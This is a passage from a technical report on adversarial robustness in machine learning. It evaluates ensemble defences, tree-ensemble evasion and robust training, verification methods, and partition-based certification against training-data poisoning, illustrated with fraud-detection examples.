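The second network only slowed the attack down, though an evaluator who stopped after 20 steps might have concluded that it had quadrupled robustness. Even without the longer run, the evaluator should have been suspicious, because adversarial images made on two unrelated networks, with no access to the ensemble, reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 22%. An attacker with full knowledge can also use those images, so a white-box attack that leaves 38% accuracy must be too weak.

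### The case of Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, is a more recent defence that seemed to have better evidence behind it. It combines predictions within a single network. It makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise to each and feeds them to the network together. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each score every class, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested the released code in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*.

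CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that the layer's top class scores 0. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest value that any layer now gives that class. Finally, it takes the third-highest remaining value for each class and outputs the class where this value is largest. In this invented example with five layers, an attack has made one layer extremely confident that a cat is a dog.

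| Layer | Cat | Dog | Cat, after step 1 | Dog, after step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| 5 | 0 | 30 | −30 | 0 |

Averaging the original scores would give 4 for cat and 8 for dog, so the one fooled layer would change the answer to dog. Step 2 of CrossMax changes nothing here because each class's highest value is already 0. The third-highest values are 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so the answer is still cat.

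The same rule also keeps information the attacker needs out of the gradient. If the attacker changes the image slightly, cat remains the top class in layers 1 to 4 and its final score stays at exactly 0. The final score for dog depends only on layer 1. The gradient therefore doesn't show how close layers 2, 3 and 4 are to switching to another top class, although the attacker will have to make some of them switch.

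Fort and Lakshminarayanan had offered two kinds of evidence for the defence. It did well against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that researchers can run without tuning it to a particular defence. And when an attacker started from a blank image and changed it without limit to make the model classify it as a cat, recognisable cat-like features appeared. Robust models often behave this way, and the features also suggested that gradients were guiding the attack properly.

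Zhang's group trained the defence with the released code and attacked 100 test images from CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They let the attack change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, and repeated each test ten times because the defence is random. The table shows the average accuracy as they strengthened the attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
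|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, but made on a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with a different loss and further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from this and another adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

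The final figures come from only 100 images and could easily be off by several points, but that error is small compared with the 51-point fall on CIFAR-10. None of the techniques was new. The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with an average, attacking that version and transferring the resulting images to the real defence.

The first version of this re-evaluation was wrong. The attack ran in several stages, and the code applied the budget at each stage to changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. The total change could therefore grow with every stage, and some changes ended up ten times larger than the budget allowed. Fort found the error, and Zhang and colleagues thank him in the corrected version. For that version, they had one program save the altered images and a separate one check them against the original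 images and the unmodified defence. This check takes little effort and would catch the same mistake in an evaluation of payment records.

### How to detect gradient masking

Two existing tests could have exposed the problem before anyone built a stronger attack. One is to plot the model's loss around an input along two directions, one leading to an adversarial example and the other at right angles to it. A gradient attack works best when this surface slopes steadily. The surface for Ensemble Everything Everywhere was full of spikes, with many small dips where an attack could get stuck. Most of the spikes disappeared when Zhang and colleagues fixed the random noise, although a large dip remained. Averaging over many draws of the noise also made the surface smoother on a large scale. The plots therefore indicated the masking and suggested a way to repair the attack.

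The other is a unit test by Zimmermann and colleagues, which checks the attack instead of the defence. The evaluator keeps most of the defended model but replaces its last layer, then trains the new layer so that every test input has an adversarial example within the budget, which a strong enough attack should find. The attack from the original evaluation succeeded on only 60% of inputs in this test, so its failure on the real model was weak evidence of robustness. Failing the test is good evidence that an attack is too weak, although an attack that passes may still be too weak for the real model.

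Comparing attacks is a simpler check. Evaluators should be suspicious if accuracy keeps falling as they add attack steps, if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or if images made on a simplified copy of the model work better than those made on the model itself. The cat-like images were poor evidence of robustness. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier defence, ME-Net, had also produced interpretable gradients and also proved only slightly robust.

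### Ensembles on network traffic

All of these results come from images. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) tested ensembles on security data, including CICIDS2017, a collection of network traffic with recorded intrusions. It limited changes to 0.05 per feature for some attacks and to a total of 1 across all features for others. It also kept the altered records consistent by changing only features that an attacker controls and recalculating any features that depend on them.

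The table shows the success rates against each detector of two black-box attacks, ZOO and HopSkipJump, and of the basic attack that worked best against it. ZOO estimates a gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the model's scores change. HopSkipJump uses only the model's decisions and searches along the boundary between "malicious" and "benign". XGBoost is a widely used program for gradient boosting.

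| Detector | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Random forest | 13.7% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| XGBoost | 22.0% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Tree ensemble | 50.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Simple neural network | 2.3% | 76.6% | 99.5% |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 39.2% | 65.6% | 98.5% |
| Mixed ensemble of trees and networks | 49.8% | 96.6% | 96.6% |

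Zhang, Liu and Dong cite ZOO's lower success on the tree ensemble than on the single decision tree as a case where combining models helped, but this comparison favors the ensemble. The random forest and XGBoost baselines, themselves ensembles, both resisted ZOO much better than the larger tree ensemble did. ZOO also fooled the ensemble of neural networks far more easily than it fooled a single network. A forest's score stays the same until some feature crosses a split, so ZOO's small changes may often reveal nothing. ZOO's low success rate on the forest therefore looks like a version of gradient masking, especially as HopSkipJump, which needs less information, succeeded on 97.9% of attempts.

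The last column matters most because an attacker can choose the method, and there the ensembles look no better than their competitors. All twelve detectors in the experiment, including several not listed here, had a worst-case attack success rate between 96.6% and 99.7%. The averages can mislead in the same way for single models. Zhang, Liu and Dong call logistic regression the most robust model, and one common gradient attack succeeded against it only 6.2% of the time, but two other gradient attacks succeeded 98.4% of the time.

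They also built an attack that mixes the changes proposed by several methods and tunes the mixture to the target. On CICIDS2017, a mixture of about 70% one method and 30% another reached a 99.5% success rate after 19 rounds of tuning. The attack still succeeded more than half the time against every type of ensemble they tested when the mixture included only black-box methods.

Adversarial training worked better than combining models. Against the kind of attack used in training, it raised the failure rate of attacks to over 95% with almost no loss of detection on ordinary records. The protection did not carry over reliably to other kinds of attack. Zhang, Liu and Dong propose training on a tuned mixture of attacks and report that the resulting models resist several attack methods and an adaptive mixture of them. This is encouraging, but the mixture is built from known methods, so the test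 is weaker evidence of resistance to attacks that work differently.

### Training the whole ensemble on adversarial examples

Grefenstette and colleagues provide some of the best evidence in favour of ensembles, because they compared theirs with a single network of about the same size. At every training step, they made adversarial examples against the averaged predicted probabilities of two networks, then trained both networks together on those examples. For comparison, they trained one network of normal size, one wide network with about as many parameters as the pair, and two networks each trained only on attacks against itself. They tested all of them on CIFAR-10 with 500 steps of PGD.

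| Model, with adversarial training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network | 44% |
| One wide network | 47% |
| Two networks trained separately, then averaged | 47% |
| Two networks trained together | 52% |

The comparison with the wide network shows that a designer could get three of the ensemble's eight extra points by using a bigger model. The other five seem to come from training the members together, since networks trained separately and then averaged did no better than the wide network.

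The members of a jointly trained ensemble can be less robust individually than the ensemble as a whole. In a four-member version, the individual networks had robust accuracies between 24% and 44%, while the ensemble reached 50%. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that each member may be more confident on the images where it is robust, giving it more weight in the average for those images, but they did not test this. Against a 20-step attack, the two-member and four-member ensembles both reached 52%, so the gain did not keep growing with size.

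They took adaptive attacks seriously for the time. Converting logits to probabilities before averaging can mask gradients, so they also attacked the four members' logits directly, targeted random and worst-case members, and doubled the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling. These attacks produced the 50% figure. But they ran them only on the four-member ensemble, and measured the two-member ensemble's five-point lead with ordinary PGD alone. Stronger standard attacks, including AutoAttack, appeared later. An advantage at equal size is plausible, but five points is only a rough estimate of it.

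### Majority votes among robust models

Joint training takes a lot of computation, and a defender may already have several robust models. Devvrit and colleagues combined networks already trained with other researchers' robustness methods, without training them further. They first added the logits of three networks trained with different objectives. Under attack, this ensemble classified 51.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while two of the three networks each did better alone.

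The weakest member caused this. On the images the attack produced, the two stronger members were still right about two-thirds of the time, but the weakest was right only 48.8% of the time and was often so confident in its wrong answer that it outweighed the others. CrossMax was meant to address this weakness of averaging. A plain majority vote, which limits each member to one vote, reached 57.3% with the same three networks, against 54.9% for the best member.

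The majority vote has no gradient, so attacking it required new methods. The most effective one takes a small step against the still-correct member that is least confident in the correct answer, and repeats this until the majority is wrong. The vote's measured accuracy depended heavily on the attack, at 65.2% when AutoAttack was run on the sum of the logits and 57.3% when AutoAttack was combined with the new method. One sign of gradient masking is a black-box attack that beats white-box attacks, but the black-box attack Devvrit and colleagues ran did worse than their best white-box attacks.

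They then tested all 35 possible trios from seven robust models. The best trio's vote reached 59.8%, compared with 57.6% for its strongest member. The 2.2-point lead is probably a little too high, because it comes from the best of 35 trios and because an attacker could try several methods on each image and keep whichever worked.

The larger problem is that running three networks takes about three times as much computation as running one, and the paper mainly compares ensembles with single members. In Grefenstette's experiment, doubling the size of a single network gained three points. Comparing ensembles of the same size is fairer. Three networks trained with the same objective reached 54.9%, barely above the 54.1% of one, while three trained with different objectives reached 57.3%. This supports the idea that members need different weaknesses, but it doesn't show whether three networks are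 a better use of computation than one large network.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Newer designs tend to combine several of these ideas. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, propose a defence called RESSAP with fraud detection as one of its intended uses. It trains many classifiers on different subsets of the features and picks a few of them at random to judge each record. To choose features, it gives each one a resilience score,

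resilience = importance + (1 − sensitivity).

Importance is the feature's share of the accuracy lost when its values are shuffled among records. Sensitivity is its share of the change in accuracy when small random noise is added to it. The score is higher for features that carry a lot of information but tolerate small errors. This is a reasonable guard against noise, but the score doesn't reflect which features an attacker can change. The purchase amount might score high even though the fraudster chooses it freely.

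Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues measure robustness mainly by the number of queries needed to evade the system, and report significant improvements on synthetic data. Their attacker sees only the system's decisions and uses a line search, which repeatedly halves the interval between a record that raises an alarm and one that passes. Random answers can easily send such a search in the wrong direction. An attacker who knew about the randomness could submit each record several times and use the most common answer, or could resubmit a promising record until it passed, as with any randomised ensemble. The number of queries this attacker would need is a better measure of the defence than the number the original search needs.

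*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ensemble to catch hate speech, rumours and extremist posts reworded to avoid detection. A language model writes several paraphrases of each post, and several detectors score the original and every paraphrase. Another network sets the weight of each score. Its starting assumptions are that a post is harder to judge if the detectors disagree about it, and that a detector is less reliable if its scores vary between paraphrases. Training alternates between the detectors and the weighting network, using adversarial posts for both.

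The system paraphrases each post because paraphrasing will probably remove evasive wording, such as a misspelling that fools a detector, but should preserve the hateful meaning. Chai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the chance of a correct decision, which rises with the number of paraphrases, and report good results against known and new attacks on three datasets. The argument depends on the detectors judging the paraphrases well. An attack that is new to a detector is not necessarily adaptive, and a harder test would be an attacker who runs the same kind of language model and searches for wordings whose paraphrases also evade the detectors. The system also needs a lot of computation. With ten paraphrases and five detectors, for example, each post would require 55 scores as well as the paraphrasing, so a fair comparison would be with a single detector large enough to use the same amount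 of computation.

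## How robust are random forests and boosted trees?

Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are common in security work. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists detecting malware, phishing and online fraud among their uses. Their scores change only when a feature crosses a threshold, so a gradient attack has no gradient to follow. The trees are still not robust, because an attacker can search for the thresholds directly. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers easily evaded a tree ensemble using only its decisions.

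### Finding the smallest change that works

For example, a bank might compute a fraud score by starting at −1.5 and adding the outputs of three trees, each with a single split. The bank raises an alarm if the final score is above 0. All features run from 0 to 1.

| Tree | Adds | When this feature is above its threshold | Value for this payment | Reduction needed to switch the tree off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
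| 1 | 2 | Amount, 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | Purchases in the past day, 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1 | Distance from home, 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The payment triggers all three trees and scores 2.5. Lowering the amount from 0.60 to 0.59 leaves the score at 2.5, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show that the amount matters. Lowering it to 0.50 switches off tree 1, but the resulting score of 0.5 still raises the alarm. The fraudster has to switch off a second tree, and tree 3 requires a smaller change than tree 2. With trees 1 and 3 off, the score is −0.5 and the payment passes.

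Three trees allow only eight combinations, which anyone can check by hand. For larger ensembles, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turned the search into a mixed-integer linear program. This is a problem with a linear quantity to minimise, linear constraints, and some variables that must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve many such problems. In the example, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ equal 1 if the corresponding tree still adds to the score and 0 if it does not. The program is then

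minimise 0.10(1 − p₁) + 0.30(1 − p₂) + 0.05(1 − p₃)

subject to −1.5 + 2p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≤ 0.

The solution is p₁ = 0, p₂ = 1 and p₃ = 0, with a total change of 0.15. A different objective would find the attack that alters the fewest features, or the one with the smallest maximum change to any feature.

Trees with several splits need more constraints. If one tree tests whether the amount is below 0.4 and another whether it is below 0.5, a "yes" to the first forces a "yes" to the second. Each tree also gets one variable per leaf (the end of a branch). Exactly one leaf per tree must be active, and it must be the one that the tree's answers lead to. The ensemble's score is the sum of the active leaves' values. Evaluators can also add domain rules, such as requiring that exactly one of several card types applies to a payment. If the solver finishes, it returns the smallest change that evades the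 model or proves that none exists.

The search for an evading input may not finish in a reasonable time, because the problem is NP-complete and no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Kantchelian and colleagues proved this using 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C". They built one tree per clause. With 13 clauses, each tree adds 1 if its clause is true and subtracts 13 if it is false, so the total is positive only if every clause is true. Any method that could always find an input with a positive score when one exists would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

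The hardness of finding the smallest change that evades the model gives the defender little protection, because an attacker only needs a change that is small enough, which may be much easier to find. Kantchelian and colleagues also wrote a fast attack that repeatedly changes whichever single feature moves the score most, until the decision flips.

The hardness of exact search is a bigger problem for evaluators, who may overestimate robustness if they rely on an approximate search. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with 1,000 boosted trees that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. The largest change to any pixel averaged 0.168 of the pixel range with a good black-box attack, compared with 0.064 with exact search.

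### Trees against other models

Kantchelian and colleagues used the same two digits to compare seven models. They chose 100 images that every model classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to each image that would make each model misclassify it. They measured change in four ways: the number of altered pixels, the sum of the alterations, the straight-line distance and the largest alteration to any pixel. The boosted trees and the random forest misclassified at most 0.25% of ordinary test images, but they were the least robust on all four measures.

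The comparison slightly favours the neural network and the support vector machine with a curved boundary, because the researchers could report only the best attack they found on each, and smaller changes may also work. But the researchers measured the linear models' robustness exactly, and the trees were less robust than those too.

Pixel values may explain part of the result, since more than 80% of the pixels in these images are fully black or fully white. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) found in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* that ordinary boosted trees often put their thresholds very close to one of these extremes. Such thresholds separate the training images well, but a tiny change to a pixel can push its value across the threshold. Features with a smoother spread of values might give different thresholds, so the ranking may not hold for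 payment records.

Kantchelian and colleagues then tried to harden the boosted trees. Before adding each new tree, they altered up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image to fool the current ensemble, and trained the new tree on both the original and altered images. After 1,000 rounds the model had trained on more than 11 million altered images, and its error on ordinary images had fallen slightly, to 0.20%. Fooling it seemed to require changing more pixels than fooling any other model, but on the other three measures it was easier to fool than before.

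The evidence that hardening did harm is stronger than the evidence that it helped. The solver could not finish on the hardened model, so the researchers used the best attacks it found within an hour. An attack that changes fewer pixels may exist, so the benefit may be smaller than it appears. On the other measures, the attacks it found were already smaller than the exact minimum for the original model, so hardening made the model easier to evade.

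Building the trees one after another may have limited this method. Boosting never revises its early trees, so the first ones in the final model were trained on few or no adversarial examples. Hongge Chen and colleagues suggest that these trees remained weak points. Adversarial training of a neural network avoids this problem because each new example can adjust the whole network.

### Choosing splits for the worst case

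Hongge Chen's group trained each tree for robustness by changing how its splits are chosen. Ordinary training tries many possible splits and keeps the one that best separates the classes. Their method assumes that an attacker can move each training record by up to ε on the feature being split, and keeps the split that best separates the classes after the most damaging moves. In their illustration, one split classifies eight of ten points correctly, but all ten are so close to the threshold that an attacker could make every answer wrong. Robust training instead chooses a split that gets only seven right, because no move of up to ε can change those answers.

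Only records within ε of the threshold can cross it, but each may end up on either side. With 50 such records there are about 10¹⁵ arrangements, and the program would have to find the worst one for every possible split. For boosted trees, Chen's group therefore checks only four arrangements: no record moves, all the records near the threshold end up on the left, all end up on the right, or all switch sides. The worst of these four is used as an approximation of the true worst case.

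This approximation worked well on the two digits. The average change needed to fool the model, measured exactly, rose from 0.064 to 0.315, while accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.7%. On cod-rna, a table of eight features describing genetic sequences, the required change rose from 0.034 to 0.054 and accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%. On three of the eleven datasets, including these two, the robust model also used deeper trees than the ordinary one.

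Andriushchenko and Hein replaced the four-case approximation with guarantees. For an ensemble of stumps (trees with one split), they can compute the worst case exactly when the budget caps the change to each feature separately. The attacker's best change to one feature then doesn't depend on the others, so they can find the worst value of each feature and add up the results. In the earlier example, a budget of 0.08 per feature lets the fraudster switch off only tree 3, so the score can't fall below 1.5 and the alarm is certain to sound. With a budget of 0.10, the fraudster can also switch off tree 1, and the payment passes.

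Deeper trees combine several features, so the worst case can't be found one feature at a time. Andriushchenko and Hein instead find the lowest score each tree can give within the attack budget and add these scores up. The sum can be too pessimistic, because one tree might give its lowest score to small payments and another to large ones, and no payment is both. But if the sum is still above the alarm threshold, no attack within the budget can succeed. During training, they add trees that reduce the loss calculated from this sum.

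The table shows results for boosted trees of depth 4. Each cell gives the error on unaltered inputs, followed by the robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. The robust error comes from an exact search, so it doesn't depend on the quality of an attack.

| Data and budget per feature | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Chen's worst-case splits | Training on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
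| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 0.7% / 81.0% | 0.0% / 27.0% | 0.7% / 13.1% | 0.7% / 6.6% |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 22.7% / 55.2% | 26.6% / 46.8% | 22.1% / 40.3% | 27.3% / 35.7% |
| cod-rna, 0.025 | 3.4% / 37.6% | 10.9% / 24.8% | 10.2% / 24.2% | 6.9% / 21.3% |
| Digits 2 and 6, 0.3 | 0.4% / 89.6% | 2.3% / 15.1% | 0.5% / 6.9% | 0.7% / 3.8% |
| Sandals and sneakers, 0.1 | 1.7% / 99.8% | 5.5% / 14.1% | 3.1% / 13.2% | 3.6% / 8.0% |

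Training on the bound gave the lowest robust error on all eight datasets tested, including three not shown here. Adversarial training did worse, although it is usually the better choice for neural networks. An attack used in training shows only some of the possible damage, whereas the bound covers all of it and, for these trees, is close to the true worst case.

The gains on images are impressive, but fraud data look more like the datasets in the first three rows, where the attack budgets and the added errors on unaltered records vary widely. On cod-rna, changing each feature by only 2.5% of its range still defeats the best model on about a fifth of records, and errors on unaltered records have doubled. The breast cancer figures look much better, but the test set has only about 140 records, so the difference between 13.1% and 6.6% amounts to nine records.

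### When some features cost more to change

Most attackers can change some features more easily than others, so a budget that is the same for every feature doesn't describe them well. Registering a new domain name, for example, is cheaper for a spammer than renting a new server. The direction of the change matters too, since removing a digital signature from malware is easy but obtaining one from Microsoft is not. Yizheng Chen and colleagues therefore ask an expert to rate the difficulty or expense of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. The training program then allows the imagined attacker larger changes where the rating is lower.

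Their program also searches for the worst case more thoroughly than the four-case method. It takes each record that could cross a threshold in turn and puts it on whichever side makes the split worse. This found a more damaging arrangement than Hongge Chen's method in 93% of cases on average. When all features were treated as equally hard to change, evading the resulting boosted trees took a change 2.78 times as large as evading ordinary ones, averaged over four datasets, and 1.25 times as large as evading Hongge Chen's.

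Some of these models would be poor detectors. On cod-rna, the false positive rate rose from 2.6% to 7.4%. The same increase on the 9,900 legitimate payments in this report's first example would raise the number of false alarms from about 250 to about 730. A robust random forest trained on readings from a machine that sometimes misfires had the opposite fault and rarely predicted the less common class. Its accuracy was still 92%, because about 90% of the readings belonged to the other class, but its ROC-AUC was only 0.75. Evading it took a change almost four times as large as evading an ordinary forest. A fraud detector that almost never raises an alarm could look robust in the same way, so evaluators should measure evasion on frauds that the detector catches and report how many it catches.

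Yizheng Chen's group tested unequal attacker costs on links posted by Twitter spammers, using about 296,000 training examples and 25 features. Many of the features describe the redirects between the posted link and the final page. The researchers rated routing a link through more countries as almost free for a spammer, but using fewer as moderately costly. They also rated posting fewer tweets as almost free, and posting many more as moderately costly because it might attract attention.

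They trained 19 robust models with different cost settings. For an adaptive attacker who used the exact search to minimise total cost, evading the best one cost 10.6 times as much as evading an ordinary model. Models trained with unequal costs could also be more accurate, with fewer false alarms, than a model trained by Hongge Chen's method with equal costs. Assuming a stronger attacker during training generally made the models less accurate but did not always make them more robust, so the settings needed tuning.

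The 10.6 is a ratio of assumed costs, not of money. The researchers derived the attacker's costs from the same ratings they used in training, so the test shows that the method works if those ratings are right. If servers became as cheap as domain names, for example, the method's advantage could shrink. A useful further test would be to train the model with one set of costs and attack it with another.

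*Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) compares two other methods, which let the defender describe the attacker in different ways. TREANT accepts rules about what an attacker can do, but it is slow because it solves an optimisation problem for every split. GROOT accepts only a range for each feature and can compute the worst case efficiently. When attackers can easily move a feature in only one direction, a simpler option is a monotonic model, whose score never falls as the feature rises. Incer and colleagues used this idea for malware, where adding material to a program is much easier than removing what it needs, so that attackers could not evade the model by adding material.

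### What verification can prove, and how fast

Verifying a prediction, or finding a certificate for it, is easy for a single tree. The tree divides all possible records into boxes, one for each leaf, and the size of the smallest evading change is the distance from the record to the nearest box with a different answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, showed that the time needed to compute this distance grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

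In an ensemble, every record lies in one box from each tree, and the program has to find which combinations of boxes are possible. If every two boxes in a combination overlap, then all of them share a common region, so the program can build up the possible combinations by checking pairs. It looks for cliques in a graph where each leaf is a point and lines join overlapping leaves. A clique is a group of points that are all joined to one another.

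There may still be far too many combinations. For K trees with n leaves each and d features, the time needed grows at most as fast as the smaller of nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ. With 200 trees of 16 leaves and only two features, (2Kn)ᵈ is about 41 million, which a computer can handle. With 30 features it is about 10¹¹⁴, which is still smaller than nᴷ, at about 10²⁴¹. These are worst-case limits, and many real models take less time.

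For large ensembles, the same researchers combine trees into groups, find the possible combinations within each group and add up the groups' worst scores. Larger groups give a more precise answer but take longer, and the user can stop at any time and still have a valid but cautious result. For a robustly trained 200-tree model tested on all ten MNIST digits, they could prove that 78% of test images were correctly classified under any change of up to 0.2 per pixel. Each image took 12.6 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for the mixed-integer program.

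The number of trees poorly predicts when exact verification becomes too slow. Kantchelian's solver handled an ordinary ensemble of 1,000 shallow trees but had not finished on the hardened one after a day. In Hongge Chen's experiments, the exact search timed out on a spam model with only 100 trees, which were deeper and used 254 features, and on a physics model with 300 trees and 28 features.

The choice of training method can make a model easier to verify. Andriushchenko and Hein's bound, which adds up each tree's worst case, is orders of magnitude faster to compute than the exact search. For their own model of the two digits, the upper bound on robust error was 4.1%, close to the true figure of 3.8%. For the ordinary model, the bound was 100% and the true figure was 89.6%. A bank that wants certificates should therefore consider verification when it chooses a training method.

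### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still studying how much computation robust trees require and what else can be proved about trees. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) addresses the computation needed for training. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) and *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) study other kinds of unstable behaviour in tree ensembles. The 2026 paper follows a method for verifying sensitivity that Ahmad and colleagues presented in 2025.

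*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) tests whether adversarial examples made for one decision tree also fool others in its Rashomon set, the collection of models that perform nearly as well as the best one. The experiment used Kantchelian's method to attack the best tree, then tried the resulting examples on the other trees. Trees whose predictions differed more from those of the attacked tree resisted better, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of six datasets. A bank could use this by training many good trees and keeping its choice secret, or by switching trees after an attack. But the experiment only tested the other trees against examples made for the best tree. An attacker who can query the new tree, or who learns which one the bank has chosen, can attack it directly, and exact search is easiest against a single tree.

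## Can voting limit the damage from poisoned training data?

Voting is a better defence against poisoning than against evasion. In an evasion attack, every member of the ensemble receives the same disguised input, such as a fraudulent payment, so a single change can fool most of them at once. A poisoned training example affects only the members that train on it, and the designer decides which ones do. If each example goes to one member out of 50, an attacker who inserts three examples can change at most three votes.

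### Bagging as a first attempt

In *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011) treated poisoned examples as a kind of outlier. Earlier work had found that bagging reduces the influence of outliers, especially if the training program draws the most outlying examples less often. Biggio and colleagues tested bagging on a widely used spam filter and a web-based intrusion detection system, and called the results preliminary but very promising.

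Standard bagging does not limit how many ensemble members train on a poisoned example. On average, about 63% of them will. The example may have little effect on any of them, since each also trains on thousands of others, but this is not guaranteed. Sampling outliers less often helps only if the poisoned examples look unusual, and a patient attacker may be able to make them look ordinary.

Random forests that use bagging have the same weakness. Gradient boosting is worse in this respect, because an example that changes the first tree can change every later one. Fraud detectors built in either of these common ways therefore lack the protection that the following methods provide.

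### Giving each example to only one member

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k non-overlapping parts and trains one ensemble member on each. A new input gets the class with the most votes, and ties go to the class with the lower index.

A hash function, a fixed rule for turning a record into a number, determines which member trains on each example. The program divides the number by k, and the remainder identifies the member. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values. The rule must depend only on the example itself. If a bank instead assigned payments to 50 members in order of arrival, one inserted payment would move every later payment to the next member, and most members would train on different data. With a hash, the inserted payment changes only one member's data. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort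 each member's examples and fix the random seeds.

The proof is short. Suppose class c wins with n_c votes and a rival class c′ has n_c′. Inserting or deleting r examples changes at most r parts, so at most r members change their votes. In the worst case, every one of those members switches from c to c′, and each switch narrows the gap by two. The prediction is safe if the gap is at least 2r, or at least 2r + 1 if c′ wins ties. The largest number of insertions and deletions that the prediction is certain to withstand is therefore

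r = ⌊(n_c − n_c′ − b) / 2⌋,

where b is 1 if c′ wins ties and 0 if it does not, and the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the rival that gives the smallest r sets the limit.

For example, suppose 50 members classify a handwritten digit, with 32 voting for 3, 14 for 8 and four for other digits. The gap is 18, so an attacker who switches nine votes from 3 to 8 can tie the two at 23. Ties go to the lower digit, so the prediction remains 3 and withstands nine inserted or deleted examples. If 8 had the 32 votes and 3 had the 14, the tie would go to 3, and the prediction would withstand only eight.

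Altering a training example can count as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may have a different hash. One member then loses the original and another gains the new version. A prediction that withstands nine insertions or deletions is therefore only certain to withstand four alterations. An alteration counts once if the hash ignores whatever the attacker changed. Flipping a label, for instance, doesn't change a hash based on the sum of the pixels, so the example stays with the same member.

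This certificate holds however the attacker chooses the poison, because it treats every member whose data changed as fully under the attacker's control. The formula already allows for an attacker who knows the hash and aims each example at a different member. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out that the original training data need not be clean. If a prediction withstands nine deletions and the data contain at most nine inserted poison examples, the ensemble gives the same answer it would have given without them. That answer may still be wrong, since the certificate only proves that it is stable.

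### How much poison the votes withstand

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic sign images with 43 classes. They report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the ensemble both classifies correctly and certifies against a given amount of poison. The third column gives the number of inserted or deleted training images at which certified accuracy is 50%.

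| Dataset and training images | Members (k) | Poison withstood on half the test images | Accuracy without attack | Average accuracy of one member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| MNIST, 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 1,000 | None | 44.5% | 23.2% |
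| Traffic signs, 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |

The certificate cannot exceed half the number of members, k/2, because changing more than half the votes changes any decision. Adding members raises this ceiling but leaves each one with less data. On MNIST, a member trained on about 20 images is right only half the time, but 3,000 such members voting together are right on 93% of images. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, going from 50 members to 250 reduces both accuracy and the amount of poison the ensemble can withstand.

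The main drawback is lost accuracy. A single ordinary network trained on all of CIFAR-10 usually classifies more than 90% of images correctly, so the 50-member ensemble loses over 20 percentage points to withstand nine poisoned images, or 0.018% of the training set. Few banks would accept that tradeoff. The result on traffic signs is better, and fraud data could resemble either case, depending on how many examples a useful fraud model needs.

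Training k models doesn't have to take k times as long as training one, because each is trained on only a small part of the data. The 50 CIFAR-10 members took about a minute and a half each, or 75 minutes on one graphics processor. The 3,000 MNIST members would take about 13 and a half hours if trained one after another, but a company could train them in parallel. Every prediction also requires running all k models, which might be practical for 50 small tree models that score card payments, but hardly for 3,000 neural networks.

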